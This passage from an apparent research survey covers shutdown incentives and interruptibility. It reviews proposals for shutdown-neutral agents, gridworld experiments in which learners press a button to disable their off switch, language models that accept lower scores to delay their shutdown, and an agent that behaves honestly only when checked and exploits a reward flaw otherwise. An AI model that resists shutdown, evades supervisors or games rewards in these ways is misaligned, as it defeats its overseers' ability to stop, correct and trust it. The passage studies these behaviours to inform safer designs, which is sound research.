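Full compensation also removes the incentive to keep a useful supervisor. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent would not accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that machinery it builds obeys a shutdown command. If a robot's supervisor steps in only before accidents, the earlier CVaR learner with α = 0.1 would sacrifice a return of as much as 25 to keep that supervisor when there is no compensation. With full compensation, it would sacrifice nothing, because the payment matches what would have followed without the interruption, including the accident.

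### Comparing only runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, starts from a gap in the theorems about shutdown incentives, which assume that agents have complete preferences. Roughly, this means that if an agent has no preference between two options, slightly improving either one will create a preference. Many people's preferences are incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

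Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a complete run and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent counts as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. An agent with only same-length preferences always picks the better of two ten-step runs, but picks at random between a ten-step run and a five-step run, however good either is.

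An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be dangerous. However, Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Resisting shutdown only makes some lengths more likely than others, so the agent is choosing between gambles over the same lengths. The argument also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely.

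Together these conditions imply neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it, however likely each length is. In Thornley's example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can allow shutdown and make 1 paperclip in a short run or 3 in a long one. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at either length, 0 or 2, but raises the chance of a long run from 10 to 90 per cent. Resisting yields more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. A neutral agent still allows shutdown, because doing so yields more paperclips at either length.

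### Applying CVaR within each length

The proof of neutrality uses only the agent's ranking at each length, and CVaR can supply that ranking. In the ten-step example, a stopped run returns 5 and a full run returns 10. A detour that lowers the return by 1 reduces these to 4 and 9, so it reduces the CVaR at each length by 1 for any α. The largest loss of return the agent would accept for the detour therefore falls to zero. But the learner has to calculate a separate CVaR for each length, because if it pools all the runs, the stopped ones make up the tail as before.

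Neutrality does not determine the choice when one action is better for short runs and another for long ones. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. To let the agent invest, Thornley adds up the expected utilities for all the run lengths and ignores how likely each length is. With one short and one long length, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3.

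Thornley's derivation of this rule does not cover CVaR, because it assumes that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change how the agent ranks them. At α = 0.5, a CVaR learner prefers a certain 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10. If each is mixed equally with a certain −10, the worst half of both mixtures is −10, so the learner is indifferent between them. A designer could still add up the CVaRs for the different lengths and get a neutral agent, but the rule would need another justification.

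A harder problem arises when the length of a run is evidence about how well it went. Suppose 5 runs in 100 go badly and return 0 at full length, while the rest return 10 if uninterrupted. A supervisor mistakenly stops 50 of the good runs halfway, and these return 5. Of the 50 runs that reach full length, a tenth are bad, so their average return is 9 and their CVaR at level 0.1 is 0. If the robot evades nearly all the stops, about a twentieth of the full-length runs are bad, so their average rises to about 9.5 and their CVaR to about 5.

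Evasion changes which runs reach full length without making any full-length run better. Yet under the adding-up rule, an agent that uses averages would accept a loss of up to 0.25 in every run to evade the stops, and one that uses CVaR would accept up to 2.5, which is again larger by a factor of 1/α. If the supervisor stopped runs at random, the share of bad runs would stay the same and neither agent would accept any loss to evade the stops.

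Thornley discusses a similar case, in which an agent that resists and survives takes this as evidence of its own power. Thornley replies that such evidence matters less as the agent learns how powerful it is. That reply doesn't help with the mistaken supervisor, because the selection continues even if the robot knows every probability. Thornley also replies that people can make the agent give up more in order to resist, and this does apply to the supervisor case.

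### Training the indifference

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents with a reward that shrinks when they repeat a length. An agent plays the same small task many times without being able to tell the rounds apart. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N counts the earlier rounds of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first round's length multiplies the second reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. Since the agent doesn't know which round it is in, it cannot take turns between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length equally often at random and then collects as much as possible.

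That proof concerns average return. With only two rounds, a CVaR learner with α of 0.5 or less would gain nothing from choosing at random, because it would still repeat a length half the time. The experiments used 64 rounds, over which an agent that always chose the same length would earn about 19 and one that tossed a fair coin would earn about 67 on average, so a CVaR learner would probably also choose at random.

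In the main experiment, a round lasts four steps unless the agent walks over a button that adds four more. The best reachable coin is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. Agents trained on an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time. They scored 0.20 on a measure of randomness that reaches 1 when both lengths are equally likely, while agents trained on the new reward scored 0.99. The new agents collected 90 per cent of the coin value available at the length they chose, and the ordinary agents collected 94 per cent.

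Because the designer may not know m in complex tasks, Thornley and colleagues ran a further test without it, varying one coin's value while the other stayed at 1. The randomness score remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that extended the method to neural networks and to grids that the agents had not seen in training. The randomness scores were 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, both standard algorithms, against 0 for ordinary training. The new agents also collected more of what was available at their chosen length than ordinary agents did, by 11 per cent with PPO and 17 per cent with A2C. Ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduced overfitting.

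They also trained four language models on written choices between shutdown times, then tested them on a kind of choice not included in training. In one example, a legal summary scores 3 if shutdown comes early, which has a 65 per cent chance, and 9 if it comes late. The model can put effort into cutting the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the scores then drop to 1 and 7. This raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline because both scores fall. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model accepted lower scores to influence shutdown, including a follow-up test with smaller gains.

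| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new reward | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

These figures date from October 2026, when Cullen and colleagues reran the experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results. Training clearly moved all four models towards neutrality, but on the main test each still paid in about two thirds or more of its answers. General randomness does not explain the change well, because the models still took the action 95 to 100 per cent of the time when it improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other, and two of them fell below 50 per cent on the small-gains test.

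But the test would not distinguish neutrality from strong risk aversion. In the legal example, a learner that applied CVaR to all outcomes together would decline the action for any α below 0.375, because the action lowers its worst scores. At α = 0.2, its CVaR is 3 without the action and 1 with it. If the action instead cut the chance of early shutdown to 5 per cent, the CVaR with the action would be 5.5, so the same learner would take the action, while a neutral agent would still decline. A test of risk-averse models would need choices like this one.

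### What neutrality costs

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be richer for not having paid, whether or not they are jailed. The dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that it could extend its run. In Thorstad's example, pressing a button adds three steps to a two-step run, which lets the agent reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however valuable the second coin is.

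Thornley had already answered a version of this comparison. The dodger's reasoning fails because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This argument defends the agent's consistency, but the agent still goes without the coin. Thornley and colleagues accept that loss because an agent that values longer runs may resist shutdown.

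For a cautious robot the loss could be serious. Suppose that one run in ten ends in a crash after five steps, with a return of −20, and that a precaution would prevent nearly all crashes but lower the return by 1. If a crash counts as the end of the run, every five-step run is a crash with or without the precaution. The precaution therefore lowers the return at both lengths, and a neutral robot declines it at any α. If the clock keeps running while the broken robot lies idle, all runs have the same length, and a learner with α = 0.1 would take the precaution. The designer must therefore ensure that only a shutdown ends a run.

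Another worry is that a series of trades can leave an agent with incomplete preferences paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might complete its preferences to protect itself, and so lose its neutrality. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this loss of money by making a plan and sticking to it.

Neutrality may also be as hard to instil as good goals, in which case it would be a poor safeguard against bad ones. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect neutrality to be easier to instil because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe the length of a run. They have not yet compared it with other conditions.

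A neutral agent could still prevent shutdown by accident, such as by building a factory on top of the only off switch. Thornley proposes having several switches. A neutral agent could also build agents that are not neutral, if doing so gave better results at every trajectory length. Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, since copying is easy and the copies would also be neutral, but the theory does not guarantee this.

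## Experiments that interrupt the learner

Researchers have trained several learners on a small grid where a robot can disable its own off switch. All the learners maximised average return, so these experiments test the theorems on safe interruptibility but not the effect of a tail objective. With a few changes, the same task would test both.

### The off-switch task

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a team at DeepMind trained a robot to cross a warehouse drawn as a grid. The robot moves one square at a time, loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The robot comes to a junction one step from the start. A corridor on the left leads to the goal through a tile where a supervisor interrupts the robot half the time. A button two steps below the junction disables the interruption.

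The direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42 if the robot isn't interrupted. Pressing the button first takes 12 steps and returns 38. An interrupted robot stays on the tile and loses 1 per step until the episode ends, for a return of −100. The direct route therefore returns −29 on average, 67 less than pressing the button first.

The team also kept a score that the robot never sees. It counts reward only in episodes without an interruption, so it is 42 for the direct route and 38 for the detour. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) write in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that they always want the robot to risk the interruption. A comment in the code released with *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes a loophole in this score. A robot that knew in advance when the supervisor would interrupt could press the button only in those episodes and still get the full score.

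The team trained two algorithms: A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow went straight to the goal, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem predicts for Q-learning. The team ran each algorithm 20 times, for 1 million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of runs because A2C was unstable. If "worst" meant lowest reward, this would have removed A2C runs that did not press the button.

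### Why Rainbow ignored the interruptions

The released code determines at the start of each episode whether the supervisor will interrupt. If so, it replaces every action the robot chooses on the tile with "up", which runs into a wall, so the robot stays there until the episode runs out of time.

Rainbow's result depended on which action the team logged during an interruption. They had to change their implementation so that Rainbow learned from the action carried out ("up") instead of the action the robot had chosen ("left"). An interrupted episode contains 96 forced steps on the tile, whereas an uninterrupted one contains a single step to the left. If the team had logged all of these steps as "left", moving left would have appeared to fail about 99 per cent of the time, although the supervisor intervenes in only half of the episodes. Rainbow would then probably have learned to press the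 button as well.

The DeepMind team also put only one observed reward in each target, whereas *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the algorithm, adds up three before using an estimate. They did this to avoid what they call partial on-policy behaviour, which they had seen in another grid where a flask of whisky makes most of the robot's later actions random. With one reward in the target, the learner drank the whisky, but with three it quickly began to avoid it. Multi-step targets cause the same problem when the learner's actions are overridden.

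Rainbow also has a distributional critic. Hessel and colleagues' version estimates the probabilities of 51 possible returns for each action, and the gridworld version uses 100. But Rainbow chooses the action with the highest average return, so it learns the information needed for CVaR without using it. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a way to make any distributional algorithm risk-sensitive with minimal changes, though without theoretical guarantees. The gridworld team did not try such a version.

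A2C and Rainbow also differ in how they explore and whether they reuse old data, so the update rule alone may not explain the difference in their results. The team did run Rainbow with a Sarsa update, but only in the whisky task, where it learned to avoid the flask.

### Changing only the update rule

Langlois and Everitt made the comparison that was missing. Their model adds one function to the usual description of a task:

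P(a | π, s) = the probability that the robot carries out action a in state s when its policy is π

Without interruptions, this is the probability that the policy chooses a. A supervisor changes that probability, sometimes in response to what the policy would do in other states.

A learner could respond to interference in two ways. It could steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by pressing the button. It could also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in, for example by behaving well only when someone is checking. Langlois and Everitt derive which responses each algorithm can learn.

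| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Steers away from interruptions? | Adapts its policy to the supervisor's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the learner's policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None; it compares total rewards | Yes | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa is nearly the same as Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. An evolution strategy tries many variants of a policy and repeatedly moves the policy towards the variants that collect the most reward.

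Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to settle on. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the supervisor replaces an action only if the policy always chooses it. The action looks best as long as the robot sometimes does something else, but once the robot always chooses it, the supervisor replaces it and another action looks better.

Their main experiment tests both responses. A robot chooses between doing a task for real and doing it in simulation, but a tenth of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. In the real task, the reward is 2 for honest work and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In simulation, the rewards are 0 and 1. Before the real task, a supervisor checks what the robot's policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the robot gets a reward of −3.

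All 100 runs of each algorithm ended as predicted. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept aborting the task. Given the rewards above, this policy averages −2.6. Empirical Sarsa took the supervisor into account when choosing a task, but not when choosing how to do it. It chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, for an average of 0.6. The evolution strategy learned to work honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task, for an average of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for working honestly in both.

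Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. A tail objective would not necessarily make the evolution strategy more honest, since at α = 0.2 the deceptive policy has a CVaR of 1.5, compared with 1 for the honest one.

In the off-switch task, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa headed away from the button, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy headed towards it. The safe and unsafe groups switched places in the whisky task, where Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the whisky's effect, as they had ignored interruptions, and drank it.

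Langlois and Everitt changed the off-switch task slightly. In the original, the supervisor's decision persists for the rest of the episode, but the robot's position does not reveal it. They added a cell where the supervisor always intervenes, and the first interruption moves the robot there. They also kept the learning rate fixed at 0.1, because a shrinking rate took too long to pass on the low value of a permanent interruption. Late in training, virtual Sarsa became more likely to press the button, and individual runs switched between strategies. They attribute this to the fixed learning rate. Their convergence theorem requires a shrinking rate, so these lapses do not contradict it, but they show that fixing the rate for practical reasons can weaken the protection.

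The main text and appendix give different numbers of runs (15 or 10) and steps (100 million or 10 million) for this experiment. The discrepancy probably does not matter much, because the algorithms differed so clearly.

Another experiment includes REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method from the same family as A2C. The learner chooses among three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, but the supervisor's rule favours whichever levers the policy is least likely to choose. The evolution strategy adapted and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa averaged −0.46 and REINFORCE averaged −0.54. A policy gradient therefore does not always maximise reward when the override depends on the policy. Langlois and Everitt leave the analysis of REINFORCE to future work. This complication does not arise in the off-switch task, where the override doesn't depend on the policy.

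### Later experiments

Three short searches, two of research preprints and one of the web, turned up no experiment that varies a learner's risk aversion while interrupting it, though a longer search might. The closest match was by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, who describe running out of resources as an implicit interruption and study how this prospect changes the risks an agent takes. The missing experiment would instead set the agent's risk aversion and observe how the agent treats interruptions.

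Other researchers changed the reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tests attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. In a grid with an off switch, an ordinary learner failed the test, while a learner with the penalty passed. A version that learned without a model of the environment left the switch alone only when the penalty was large. Thornley and colleagues' same-length training also changes the reward but not risk aversion.

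Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the original off-switch task with a limit of 50 steps, without explaining the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.3. Its average return was −1.6, close to the −4 expected from always taking the direct route under this limit. But the model mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, so its score is not evidence that it was indifferent to interruption. The two GPT models mostly failed to reach the goal. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on other grids.

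*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) did explain how the grid worked. With ordinary prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route and pressed the button. It still did so when it could reflect on its rewards between attempts. When it also received a warning each time it stepped on the button, it wrote itself a rule against doing so and took the 8-step route. The warning pointed directly to the button, so the model could learn to avoid the button without becoming indifferent to being stopped.

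### A test that varies risk aversion

The off-switch task needs a different interruption probability to reveal the effect of a tail objective. At 50 per cent, even a risk-neutral learner that counts interruptions should press the button. The released code lets researchers change this number. The detour costs 4, and an interruption reduces the return by 142, from 42 to −100. By the earlier break-even formula, a learner that counts interruptions should press the button when

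142 × p/α > 4

as long as p, the probability of interruption, is no larger than α. For p = 0.02, the risk-neutral learner should take the direct route, while a CVaR learner should press the button if α is below 0.71.

The test should compare average return with CVaR at several levels, such as 0.5 and 0.1, and an off-policy update with an on-policy one. The cleanest way to make the second comparison is to follow Langlois and Everitt and use two versions of one algorithm that differ only in whether the update uses the best next action or the one carried out. Both versions could use a running target.

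Finally, the researchers should compare overrides with terminations. If an interruption ends the episode on the tile, the return is −4 and the loss is only 46, because the robot no longer receives the penalty for standing still. Raising the probability of termination to 6.2 per cent makes the average loss equal to that from overrides at 2 per cent. The table gives the undiscounted value each learner should assign to the direct route and the route it should choose. The value of the detour is always 38.

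| Update and type of stop | Average return | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy, override | 42, direct | 42, direct | 42, direct |
| On-policy, override | 39.2, direct | 36.3, button | 13.6, button |
| Off-policy, termination | 39.2, direct | 36.3, button | 13.6, button |
| On-policy, termination | 39.2, direct | 36.3, button | 13.6, button |

The only random event in this layout is the interruption, which comes after the robot chooses a route. Once the robot's own exploration has faded, static CVaR, nested CVaR and a distributional critic that picks the action with the highest CVaR therefore give the same values, though they can disagree in other settings. Discounting changes the predictions. With the gridworld team's discount factor of 0.99, an on-policy learner facing overrides should switch to the button at about α = 0.37 instead of 0.71.

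The off-policy learner with overrides would give the most informative result. If it went straight for the goal at α = 1 but pressed the button at α = 0.1, this would count against the argument that off-policy protection survives a tail objective. The researchers would first have to check that the log contained the actions carried out, that each target used only one observed reward, and that the starting target came from the learned values, because logged returns would include the effects of the interruptions.

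For the other three combinations, the learner should switch to the button at the α given by the formula. Halving the probability of interruption should halve that α, from 0.71 to about 0.36. If the learner pressed the button more often at low α however rare interruptions were, something other than the break-even cost would have to explain it. Runs without interruptions would help check for this, since every learner should then take the direct route.

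A learner that counts interruptions but still takes the direct route at α = 0.1 would be harder to interpret. The grid is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, so this result would mean the learner was failing to optimise its own objective. The break-even cost would then be a poor guide to how that algorithm behaves in practice.

This could easily happen with a policy gradient that learns from the worst episodes. In the original task, with interruptions half the time, if the robot takes the direct route in more than a fifth of episodes, the worst tenth of episodes all return −100. The gradient is then zero, and the robot may never learn to press the button. It would pass the original test only because it had stopped learning. A distributional critic can fail in a similar way if it cannot represent returns as low as −100.

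Two further conditions would help identify the cause of any button-pressing. One records the stops as truncations, which the released code also supports. The other, proposed in *Enter the Matrix*, moves an interrupted robot into a simulation where it seems to keep working and earning reward. In both, the direct route should be worth 42 at every α if the value estimates and the simulation are accurate. The code also includes a layout with the interruption tile on the longer of two routes. A learner that chose that route would be seeking interruptions, which a test with only a button might miss.

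## Experiments in which failure or intervention ends the episode

Many researchers have trained risk-averse learners on tasks where a mistake ends the episode, and others have trained robots to need fewer human interventions. These experiments bear on interruption only indirectly, because the stop usually follows a failure such as a fall. A learner that avoids such stops also does its task better. Doing the task better would not reduce the stops an operator makes for unrelated reasons, such as replacing a part.

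### Dying in games and falling over

In many Atari games, a player who loses the last life can't score any more points. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* compares learners that differed only in their rule for choosing actions, using six games. A learner that used CVaR at α = 0.1 scored much higher than a risk-neutral learner, which used average return, on Asterix and Assault, but somewhat lower on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking learner did significantly worse than the risk-neutral one on three of the six games.

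The paper suggests that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which brings more points in many games, but it leaves the question open. It compares average scores but does not report the worst scores or how long the games lasted.

The gains on Asterix and Assault are not evidence that the learner sacrificed points to stay alive. No policy can have a higher average score than the best risk-neutral one. If the cautious learner scored higher on average, the risk-neutral learner had fallen short of its own objective, and caution must have helped training in some way. A learner that gave up points to survive would have a lower average score and fewer early deaths. The results on Q*bert and Space Invaders might be examples of this, but average scores alone are not enough to tell.

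Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) also report tail returns and episode lengths in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots on fixed logs of earlier behaviour, without new trials. Two of the robots, the two-legged Walker and the one-legged Hopper, can fall, which ends the episode. Otherwise it lasts 500 steps. The table compares their risk-averse learner, O-RAAC, with two risk-neutral learners, O-D4PG and BEAR. O-D4PG is the closer comparison because it also has a distributional critic. Each entry gives CVaR at α = 0.1, average return and average number of steps.

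| Robot and quality of the log | O-RAAC, α = 0.1 | O-D4PG | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 751 / 1,282 / 397 | 31 / 308 / 249 | 517 / 1,318 / 468 |
| Walker, expert | 1,172 / 2,006 / 432 | 773 / 1,870 / 405 | 1,017 / 1,783 / 463 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,416 / 1,482 / 499 | 1,008 / 1,098 / 359 | 1,252 / 1,575 / 481 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 / 1,385 / 494 | 606 / 783 / 268 | 852 / 1,180 / 431 |

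O-RAAC had the best tail return in every row and stayed up longer than O-D4PG. It also had a higher average return than O-D4PG every time, so O-D4PG had again failed to maximise average return, its own objective. BEAR stayed up longer than O-RAAC on both Walker logs, although Armengol Urpí and colleagues write that O-RAAC outlasts its competitors wherever episodes can end early. The medium Hopper log comes closest to a trade-off, since O-RAAC's average return there was 93 points lower than BEAR's but it stayed up 18 steps longer.

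More caution did not reliably lengthen episodes either. On the medium Walker log, O-RAAC lasted 479 steps when trained with α = 0.25 but only 397 with the more cautious α = 0.1. On the medium Hopper log, it lasted 419 steps with α = 0.25 and 499 with α = 0.1.

The reward makes these results harder to interpret. At each step where Walker leans beyond a certain angle, it has a one in ten chance of losing 30 points; for Hopper the loss is 50. The robot falls only at twice that angle, so a cautious learner has a reason to stay upright even if falling lost it no reward. A controller can also stay up for the whole episode and still have a poor tail return. The one that produced the medium Walker log stayed up for all 500 steps but leaned so much that its CVaR was −56.

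A cautious learner can have longer episodes without avoiding their end. In another of their tests, a car loses 10 points per step and gains 370 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. Above a speed limit, it also has a one in five chance per step of losing another 25. The risk-neutral car arrived in 24 steps, with an average return of 79.8 and a CVaR of 15.6. The cautious car never broke the limit and took 33 steps, and both its average and its CVaR were 48. Its average return was about 32 points lower, and its worst outcomes were better by about the same amount. Its episodes were longer only because it drove more slowly to the goal, which both cars were rewarded for reaching.

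### Paying to avoid a guard

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a maze in which a cautious learner should take a longer route to avoid a guard. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where the guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes. The guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32, with small losses more common than large ones.

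On the short route, payments average 6.4 points over all episodes. This is less than the penalty for the long route's extra steps, so a risk-neutral learner should take the short route. The worst 5 per cent of episodes are the quarter of guarded ones with the largest payments, which average about 76 points under the given distribution. Counting payments alone, a CVaR learner with α = 0.05 should accept a detour with a penalty of up to 76 points, twelve times what a risk-neutral learner should accept. No detour in this maze can lose that much, because the total step penalty is capped at 32.

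The risk-neutral learner took the short route, as expected. A standard CVaR policy gradient, which learns only from the worst 5 per cent of episodes, took neither route. It avoided the guard by never reaching the target, for a return of −32. In the tail, this is better than the short route, but it is much worse than the long one. During training, up to half of the episodes in a batch reached the target by the long route, but none was among the worst 5 per cent, so the learner never used them. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches all returned exactly −32, and the gradient was zero.

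Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove a bound on how likely the learner is to escape it. If a quarter of episodes share the same lowest return, α is 0.05 and each update uses 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. The same bound applies if a supervisor stops a quarter of all episodes, these all have the same return and no other episode has a lower return.

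Their own algorithm, CeSoR, starts at α = 1 and lowers it to the target over the first 80 per cent of training. It also samples difficult conditions (here, episodes with a guard and high payments) more often and corrects for this in the update. CeSoR learned the long route. Lowering α gradually without the extra sampling produced the short route, and the extra sampling alone left the learner stuck.

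Two further tests used α = 0.01. In the first, a car spends 30 seconds following an erratic driver, who brakes hard in about 4 per cent of episodes. CeSoR kept a greater distance than the risk-neutral learner, avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral learner had, and reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent. Greenberg and colleagues penalise each time step in which the cars overlap but do not describe a crash as ending the episode, so this test measures caution about collisions, not about being stopped. In the second test, the learner rents servers to handle user requests, which peak suddenly in one episode out of 72 on average. CeSoR's CVaR of the cost was 44 per cent lower than the risk-neutral learner's, and its average cost was 7 per cent higher.

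Of these experiments, the maze is closest to the break-even calculation. All the learners faced the same guard and the same rewards, and the one that successfully optimised the tail of its return distribution gave up more reward to avoid the guard than it would have lost to the guard on average. However, the guard only charges a fee and does not stop the learner, and the learner cannot remove it.

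### Rewards that make interventions costly

Some designers treat each intervention as a sign of a mistake, so they use the reward or the termination signal to train the learner to avoid interventions. All the learners in this part maximise average return.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use an automatic supervisor with a backup policy, such as braking. The supervisor estimates how likely the robot is to end up in an unsafe state if it takes its chosen action, and how likely if it takes the backup's action instead. If the chosen action is riskier by more than a set margin, the backup takes over.

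After an intervention, the robot continues under the backup policy, but the learner's data record the action the robot chose, a reward of −1 and a terminal state. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an intervention at the start therefore reduces the recorded return from 100 to −1. Recording interventions this way removes the protection that Q-learning has against overrides.

Wagener and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the recorded task avoids interventions completely, provided that wherever some action would trigger the supervisor, another action would not. Since rewards are otherwise never negative, the alternative always yields more than the −1 penalty for an intervention. Without this condition, an optimal policy might lead to an intervention because the rewards the robot collected on the way exceeded the penalty. Wagener and colleagues mention an external kill switch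 as a possible backup and require the same condition for it. Random presses of the switch would violate the condition, because no action could prevent them.

Most of the argument carries over to CVaR. Replacing an intervention with an alternative raises the return from that point on in every outcome, so it cannot lower CVaR at any α. But a CVaR learner could accept interventions in its best runs, because those runs lie outside the tail. Complete avoidance therefore doesn't require greater risk aversion here, and greater risk aversion could even weaken avoidance.

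In simulations with a point robot and a running robot called Half-Cheetah, this method caused far fewer safety violations during training than standard methods for constrained learning. In their main results, Wagener and colleagues counted violations rather than interventions. When they removed the supervisor after training, the Half-Cheetah stayed safe if the supervisor had planned several steps ahead. If the supervisor had used a simple rule of thumb, the robot was consistently unsafe, although it had committed no violations during training. The researchers suspect that this rule sometimes left the robot with no acceptable action.

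In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) use a milder signal to train a four-legged robot called Solo. When the robot violates a limit, such as one on joint torque, the episode continues but the learner loses a fraction δ of its current and future reward. The fraction grows with the size of the violation relative to recent ones. For most limits, its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. For dangerous events, such as the robot's body hitting the ground, the maximum is 1.

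A violation at δ = 0.25 reduces a future reward of 100 to 75, and a second one immediately afterwards reduces it to about 56. The learner can therefore tell a small violation from a large one and learn to recover. When Chane-Sane and colleagues instead removed all future reward after any violation, the robot learned nothing. They think it broke some limit at every step early in training, so it never received any reward. With graded reductions, its total reward on flat ground was 683, and it exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A competing method scored 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time.

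The real robot then crossed an obstacle course after each of two versions of the training. In the first version, it earned reward for following the commanded speed. It exceeded its torque limit only 0.5 per cent of the time, but it often did not try to climb stairs sideways and succeeded in 42.5 per cent of attempts. In the second version, failing to follow the command was itself a violation. The robot succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts at the sideways stairs but exceeded the torque limit 1.7 per cent of the time across the whole course. Chane-Sane and colleagues think the second version led the robot to explore unsafe movements more readily. Another likely reason is that the robot could no longer avoid violations by standing still.

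In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), interventions are the only source of reward. A person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The step just before each intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. The person's corrections need not be good, because the robot learns from the decision to intervene. For example, a safety driver who brakes just before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving but a clear sign that something went wrong earlier. The learning algorithm is off-policy, but this does not remove the incentive to avoid intervention when the intervention changes the reward.

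In simulation, an artificial expert usually intervened when its own action looked clearly better than the robot's. For comparison, another expert intervened at random. The table gives scores averaged over experts of three skill levels, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. HG-DAgger imitates the expert's corrections.

| Task | RLIF, interventions after poor actions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
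|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robotic hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walker | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| Hopper | 109 | 91 | 49 |

RLIF reached a score of 103 with the weakest Walker expert, which scored about 20. In the pen task, the rate of interventions after poor actions fell during training while the success rate rose. Luo and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success after seven rounds of training.

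RLIF's rewards are never positive, which can make ending the episode early attractive, as it was for the robot that lost 1 per step. In their theory, Luo and colleagues use a reward of 1 for each step without an intervention and 0 otherwise, and note that adding 1 to every reward does not change the result. That is correct for the endless task they analyse, but not if a fall ends the episode. Suppose the expert intervenes by mistake on 5 per cent of steps and γ is 0.99. With rewards of 0 and −1, walking forever is worth −0.05/0.01 = −5, whereas falling after a single intervention is worth about −1. With rewards of 1 and 0, walking forever is worth 95 and falling is worth almost nothing. The high Walker and Hopper scores suggest that the robots did not learn to fall on purpose when interventions followed poor actions. With random interventions and the weakest expert, Walker scored only 19.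 Early falls might be part of the reason, but random interventions also provide little information about how to walk.

### Avoiding the cause of a stop or blocking the stop

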